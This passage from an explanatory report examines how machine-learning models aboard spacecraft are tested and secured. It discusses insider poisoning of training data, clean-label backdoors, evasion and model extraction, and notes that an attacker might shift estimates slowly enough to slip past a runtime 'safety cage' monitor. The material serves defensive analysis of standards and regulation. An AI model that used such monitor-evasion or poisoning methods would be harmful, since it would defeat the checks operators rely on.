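The table counts risks without weighting them, so dividing the risks differently would change the counts. The analysis also rests on reasoning about motives and access, with no data on how often insiders have carried out such attacks. It is still a useful correction to the location weights in the FRAME assessment. Those weights mainly reflect how hard it is for an outsider to reach a model, but an insider who prepares the training data can poison a model for the spacecraft bus as easily as one for the ground.

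The two analyses seem to disagree about who would poison a model, but a competitor and an insider could do it together. Shigol and colleagues distinguish six groups of attackers, from activists to states, and associate poisoning with competitors who want to degrade a rival's system. Weber and Franke define compromised insiders as people who work with outside attackers for money, so a competitor could pay an insider who has the necessary access. Engineers could examine this case by running FRAME once for an outsider and once for an insider, then comparing the rankings.

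Human error appears in six of the 16 risks, which is a reason to start with controls that work against both mistakes and sabotage, such as restricted access to training data, separately stored hashes and backups. These controls are worth having even if the insider threat is smaller than Weber and Franke suppose.

### The public incident record

Real incidents would be a better basis for a ranking than judgement. Poirier (2026), a researcher at ETH Zurich, counted 407 cyberattacks on the space sector in 2025 by searching criminal forums, hundreds of Telegram channels and other open sources for *Space Sector Faced More Than One Cyberattack Per Day in 2025*. According to Maldonado (2026), in *407 ciberataques al sector espacial, ninguno contra un satélite*, none of these attacks touched a satellite in orbit.

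Many such operations are simple. The Jerusalem Post reports that an earlier ETH Zurich study found 237 operations since the Israel–Hamas war began in October 2023, a third of them during the 12-day war between Israel and Iran. Vedomosti's *Космические пираты уже за углом* (2026) adds that 71% were denial-of-service attacks, which involve no learned model and flood a website or online service with traffic until it stops responding.

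The timing suggests that politics drives much of this activity. Poirier said in Via Satellite's *Space Sector Faces 400% Surge in Cyberattacks Amid Iran War, Experts Say* (2026) that every geopolitical crisis brings attacks on the space sector, and the article describes activist hackers and states as increasingly converging. Weber and Franke don't treat activists as a separate source, because they consider activists' abilities similar to those of terrorists. Activists may be overrepresented in the count, however, because they often want publicity and announce their attacks on the kind of channels Poirier searched, while someone bribing an engineer to alter training data would not.

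More serious incidents have also involved ground systems. The 2022 attack on Viasat's KA-SAT network disabled tens of thousands of modems without touching the satellite, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In December 2025, an attacker claimed to have stolen more than 200 GB from ESA, including source code, access tokens and the automated systems that build and release software. ESA confirmed only that the incident may have affected a very small number of external servers used for unclassified engineering work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Space Agency Confirms Server Breach*. The article doesn't mention any learned model, but an attacker with similar access to a team that trains one could steal or poison it.

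These incidents support giving the ground segment more weight than the spacecraft. They can't show whether poisoning is a greater risk than evasion, because none of the accounts describes an attack on a learned component. Peled and colleagues' catalogue doesn't confirm such an attack either.

### What under-reporting does to the evidence

The absence of known attacks offers little reassurance, because most attacks probably don't become public. According to Infosecurity Magazine, operators record incidents as anomalies, contractors deal with them quietly, and governments classify those that affect military systems. Attacks on learned models are probably even less visible, since they can pass for ordinary errors.

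Suppose N attacks on learned models have taken place, and each had a probability d of becoming public. If they are independent, the chance that none became public is

(1 − d)<sup>N</sup>

If half of all attacks become public, the chance that five would all stay hidden is only about 3%, so the clean record would be good evidence that there have been few or none. If only one in 20 becomes public, the chance that 20 attacks would all stay hidden is 36%, and even for 58 attacks it is about 5%. Nobody knows what share of attacks become public, so the record can't rule out dozens of attacks.

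Attacks on the learned models in spacecraft are not necessarily likely. Few spacecraft depend on such models so far, and attackers have had easier targets in websites, modems and company servers. Attacks could become more common as more missions use these models, even if each model is no easier to attack than before.

Operators could make the record more informative without publishing sensitive details. For each unexplained anomaly, they could note whether a learned model contributed and keep the evidence investigators would need to look for tampering.

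## What space standards and laws require of learned components

European operators largely decide for themselves how to test and protect a learned model in space. The main guidance is a voluntary handbook, and the proposed EU Space Act was still under negotiation in August 2026. The handbook gives useful advice on data, backups and monitoring, but it covers deliberate attacks in one paragraph and lists two defences that researchers had already discredited.

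### How engineers qualify ordinary flight software

To qualify flight software, engineers collect evidence that it meets its requirements. They link each requirement to the code that implements it and to a test of that code, and they measure coverage, the share of the code that the tests have run. The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), a joint body of ESA, national space agencies and industry associations, publishes a software standard that separates verification from validation (ECSS, 2025). Verification checks each stage of the work against the one before, and validation checks the finished software against its requirements.

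Suppose software must raise an alarm when a battery falls below 27.0 V. An engineer can find the line that compares the voltage with 27.0 and test both outcomes with inputs of 26.9 V and 27.1 V. If a programmer typed 72.0 by mistake, a reviewer could see the error, and the 27.1 V test would fail.

A neural network's code is mostly loops that multiply inputs by weights and add up the results. Processing a single image runs nearly every line, so one test gives almost full code coverage, even if the weights are random numbers. No line of code and no single weight corresponds to a requirement such as Φ-sat-1's 1.2% limit on false positives. Ordinary software qualification is still worth doing because it can catch mistakes in the code that loads the weights and prepares the images, but it provides little evidence about the model's behaviour.

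ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) describes a substitute called neuron coverage. In one version, a set of tests has full coverage if every hidden unit gives a positive output for at least one input. A handful of tests might fully cover a network with 192 hidden units, the number in InnoCube's controller, but those units could in principle be on or off in 2<sup>192</sup> (about 6 × 10<sup>57</sup>) combinations. Full coverage is therefore weak evidence of a good model, although low coverage is a sign of poor tests.

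### What the handbook advises

The handbook acknowledges that learned models "cannot be verified and validated for critical applications based on standard requirements", but it does not supply replacement requirements. ECSS describes it as supporting material and leaves each project to define its own standards, although a customer could make parts of it binding by writing them into a contract. The draft that ECSS (2023) released for public review was titled "Machine learning qualification handbook". The final title omits "qualification", which is more accurate because following the handbook's advice does not qualify a model.

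Much of the advice concerns data. Developers should describe the conditions in which the model will work, called its operational design domain, and check that their data cover them. They should use the test set only once, to evaluate the best candidate, and never add artificially altered copies to it. The main text of the CloudScout paper suggests that its published results include noisy copies and training images, which would go against this advice. ECSS also warns against leakage, in which information from the test set reaches the model during training. The Jason-1 team risked this by putting neighbouring frames of one approach into both the training and test sets.

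As a rule of thumb, ECSS suggests aiming for an F1 score above 0.9 and discarding a classifier that scores below 0.8. With TP for correct detections, FP for false alarms and FN for misses,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

CloudScout scores 0.89 if "cloudy" counts as the detection and 0.94 if "clear" does, so the same results can fall below or above 0.9. Neither score shows whether the filter meets the mission's limit on lost images. ECSS says that the acceptable level depends on the application. The score has no meaning for a controller that outputs torques.

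ECSS advises developers to try simple, readable models first and to accept an opaque one only if the gain in performance justifies it. It cautions that explanation methods give only a partial understanding. It suggests testing robustness with noise, unfamiliar inputs and especially important cases. It finds formal verification difficult even for shallow networks.

The handbook proposes imitating radiation with bit-flip attacks on the weights. Such attacks are a reasonable way to look for the worst case, but not to estimate the typical effect.

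The main protection is a "safety cage", a runtime monitor built from conventional software or hardware. In one example, a chaser spacecraft uses an image model to estimate its distance from a target. A Kalman filter calculates bounds for that distance, and an estimate outside them raises an alarm. The chaser can then rely on other sensors or back away. An attacker who shifted the estimates slowly enough might avoid raising the alarm.

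ECSS adds the rule "Do not mitigate ML with more ML", because two learned models may fail for the same reason. Under that rule, the learned attack detector for Jason-1 could provide extra warnings but could not serve as the chaser's safety cage.

After launch, operators should monitor the model for drift, log its results and keep earlier versions. ECSS recommends several ways to introduce an update gradually. One is shadow deployment, in which the new model runs alongside the old one, and the spacecraft uses only the old model's output until the team has compared the two outputs. For a cloud filter, the comparison would reveal the scenes on which the two versions disagree, but not those that both wrongly discard.

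ECSS leaves training in orbit out of scope because it considers it unlikely in the near future. That prediction was already doubtful in 2024, since OPS-SAT had demonstrated training in orbit.

### One paragraph on attacks

The handbook's paragraph on adversarial testing names poisoning, evasion and model extraction, and advises developers to consider which attacks are feasible for each application. It lists possible defences, including adversarial training, gradient masking and defensive distillation. Gradient masking gives only the appearance of robustness. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the first one's probabilities, had failed in 2016 against the attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. A developer could choose either of these two defences from the list and gain little protection.

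Two other passages understate the threat from attackers. In its advice on failure analysis, ECSS assumes that developers need not consider safety during training, and it treats the finished model as the smallest unit of software. Engineers would still ask what happens if the model gives a wrong output, so they could plan for the effects of poisoning, but nothing would prompt them to ask how someone could tamper with the training data.

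The ECSS handbook also lists being "not easy to steal" as a strength of learned models, reasoning that they contain many parameters and that partial information is almost useless. CloudScout suggests otherwise, since its file is small and a working replica exists. Elsewhere, the handbook quotes much better advice: "access to the model should be treated with equal care as the raw data".

### Why criticality should set the burden of proof

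ECSS grades software from A to D according to the worst effect of a failure and whether a backup would prevent it.

| Worst effect of a failure | No backup | Approved backup |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, such as loss of life or of a crewed spacecraft | A | B |
| Critical, such as loss of the mission | B | C |
| Major degradation of the mission | C | D |
| Minor or negligible | D | D |

The backup can be hardware, software or an operating procedure. Backup software takes the grade that the model would have had without a backup. The handbook does not cover grade A, so it offers no way to justify a learned model that could cause a catastrophe on its own.

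The advice that test data should represent the operating conditions shows how much the grade matters. If n independent tests drawn from those conditions all succeed, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p when

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> ≤ 0.05, or n ≈ 3/p

To show that a cloud filter wrongly discards at most 1.2% of clear images, developers would need to test it on about 250 clear images with no errors, or more if a few errors occur. To show this separately for ice, salt and desert, they would need about 250 clear images of each. This is realistic once the satellite has sent down enough raw images, and a person can check the answers by eye.

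A learned attitude controller must cover far more conditions, including every combination of attitude, rotation rate, wheel speed and sensor fault. InnoCube's 13 successful turns in December 2025 show only that its failure rate is below about 21%, if those turns were typical. Demonstrating a rate below one failure in 1,000 would take about 3,000 turns without a failure, or ten days at five minutes each. Demonstrating a rate below one in a million would take 28 years. Developers can run millions of turns in simulation, but they have to show that the simulation represents the real satellite, and InnoCube's simulation omitted two faults in the satellite's wheels.

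Thirteen turns may be enough for InnoCube. The satellite can survive tumbling, so a failed turn mostly wastes time, and its controller could reasonably be graded D. On a repair spacecraft, the same 105 KB file could cause major damage to another satellite, a consequence ECSS classes as critical, so it would be graded B, or C with a backup. Near a crewed station, it would be graded A, or B with a backup.

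The network is the same in each case, but the evidence required ranges from a dozen turns to more than any test campaign could provide. At the higher grades, it is more practical to draw most of the evidence from a simple backup that engineers can analyse by ordinary methods.

These grades are less useful for security. A cloud filter might get a D because losing pictures does little harm to the spacecraft, yet the Thales team used an ordinary experiment on OPS-SAT to reach the satellite's attitude control. Losing pictures may also affect users differently from the mission, since users could be relying on them to find a fire. Engineers therefore need to assess separately what an attacker could reach through the model and who depends on its output.

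### What the threat catalogues list

Threat catalogues list attacks for engineers to consider. One such catalogue, SPARTA, has expanded its coverage of poisoning since 2022. SPARTA's *Modify On-Board Values* (2022), as revised in March 2026, describes clean-label backdoors, false labels and corrupted calibration data, and warns that a poisoned model can reach a spacecraft as a routine update. It calls the integrity of training data "a foundational security requirement, not merely a data quality concern".

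A second entry, SPARTA's *On-Board Values Obfuscation* (2022), covers poisoning an intrusion detector so that it later overlooks the attacker. In NIST's terms this attack is poisoning, although the entry's title refers to evasion. Neither entry covers copying a model or attacking an uncompromised one with crafted inputs, such as the painted cloud pattern.

SPARTA's countermeasures also include a warning that applies to safety cages. An attacker may trigger a protective response on purpose, so designers should check that no automatic response leaves the spacecraft easier to attack. For example, if a cage switches off the main controller whenever two sensors disagree, an attacker could disable that controller by forging one reading.

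ESA's catalogue, *Space Attacks and Countermeasures Engineering Shield (SPACE-SHIELD)*, covers the space segment and communication links, but not the ground, where most training takes place. Its entries on backdoors and data manipulation describe ways to alter software, stored data and transmissions, but don't mention learned models. ESA also lists a side-channel attack in which a satellite measures the electromagnetic emissions of another nearby. At such a distance, this seems a far-fetched way to steal a model's weights.

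MITRE, a US research organisation, maintains a separate catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems in general, which does include evasion and model extraction. ATLAS is not written for spacecraft, so a mission team would have to combine it with SPARTA or SPACE-SHIELD. MITRE has already made one such link by reproducing SPARTA's poisoning entry as *Poison AI/ML Training Data* in D3FEND, a catalogue of defences.

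### The EU Space Act and the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the EU Space Act in June 2025 to set common rules on the safety, cybersecurity and sustainability of space activities. The Act imposes no duties until it takes effect, and it first needs the approval of both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. The Parliament had not yet adopted its first-reading position, according to the International Bar Association's *EU Space Act*. Agence Europe's *Member states note progress on Space Act* reports that Andrius Kubilius, the EU's space commissioner, hoped for an agreement in the second half of 2026.

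E+H's *EU Space Act vs NIS2* explains that the Commission wanted a separate cybersecurity regime for the space sector, while the Council's draft of 30 March 2026 relies on the EU's existing cybersecurity law. The Council's approach would probably simplify compliance for companies that already follow that law. It also makes detailed rules for onboard models less likely, because the existing law covers many industries.

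Most of the Act might not apply to ESA's own missions. Gleiss Lutz, a law firm, reports that the Council wants to remove international organisations from the Act's scope, so they would have no direct obligations unless they signed an agreement with the EU. These organisations would still have to register and hold a certificate to provide space-based data or services within the EU.

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to few onboard models. Its strictest duties for permitted systems apply to high-risk uses, which include safety components of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and utilities. Spacecraft are not on the list, and the Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A filter that sorts scientific images seems not to be high-risk. A model that keeps a commercial communications network running could be, because the network might count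 as critical digital infrastructure.

### Binding rules or flexible standards

The case for binding rules is strongest where a failure harms people who had no say in the risk. A company that skips an expensive test saves money, but if its satellite breaks up in a collision, every operator in nearby orbits has to avoid the debris. Kubilius similarly argues that satellites with both civil and military uses should meet the same technical obligations as others, because they are as likely to collide or be attacked and because identical obligations would prevent companies from avoiding the rules. Another advantage of a single EU law is that it would replace differing national rules.

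Opponents object on legal and practical grounds. The Journal of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Faces Legal Questions, U.S. Pushback* (2026) reports a formal objection from the US government and scrutiny by the EU's own legal advisers. Methods for learned models also change faster than legislation. If the handbook's list of defences had become law in 2024, a company could have complied by using gradient masking. Nor can a law usefully require a test that finds every backdoor, because no such test exists.

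These objections apply mainly to rules that prescribe techniques. A law could instead require operators of the most critical models to show that their backup works without the model, keep a record of the model's training data and versions, and report suspected tampering. Operators of small experimental satellites could have lighter duties. Technical methods would stay in standards, which experts can revise more easily.

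ECSS may be preparing such a standard. A chart of standards from ECSS (2025) includes one called "Machine learning software engineering, verification and validation", with a code that probably marks it as new. An ESA project is developing methods for checking models that monitor telemetry, navigate by camera and analyse images of Earth. The project aims to extend the handbook and move towards an industry-wide standard. ESA and other customers could require their suppliers by contract to follow that standard, without waiting for the EU Space Act.
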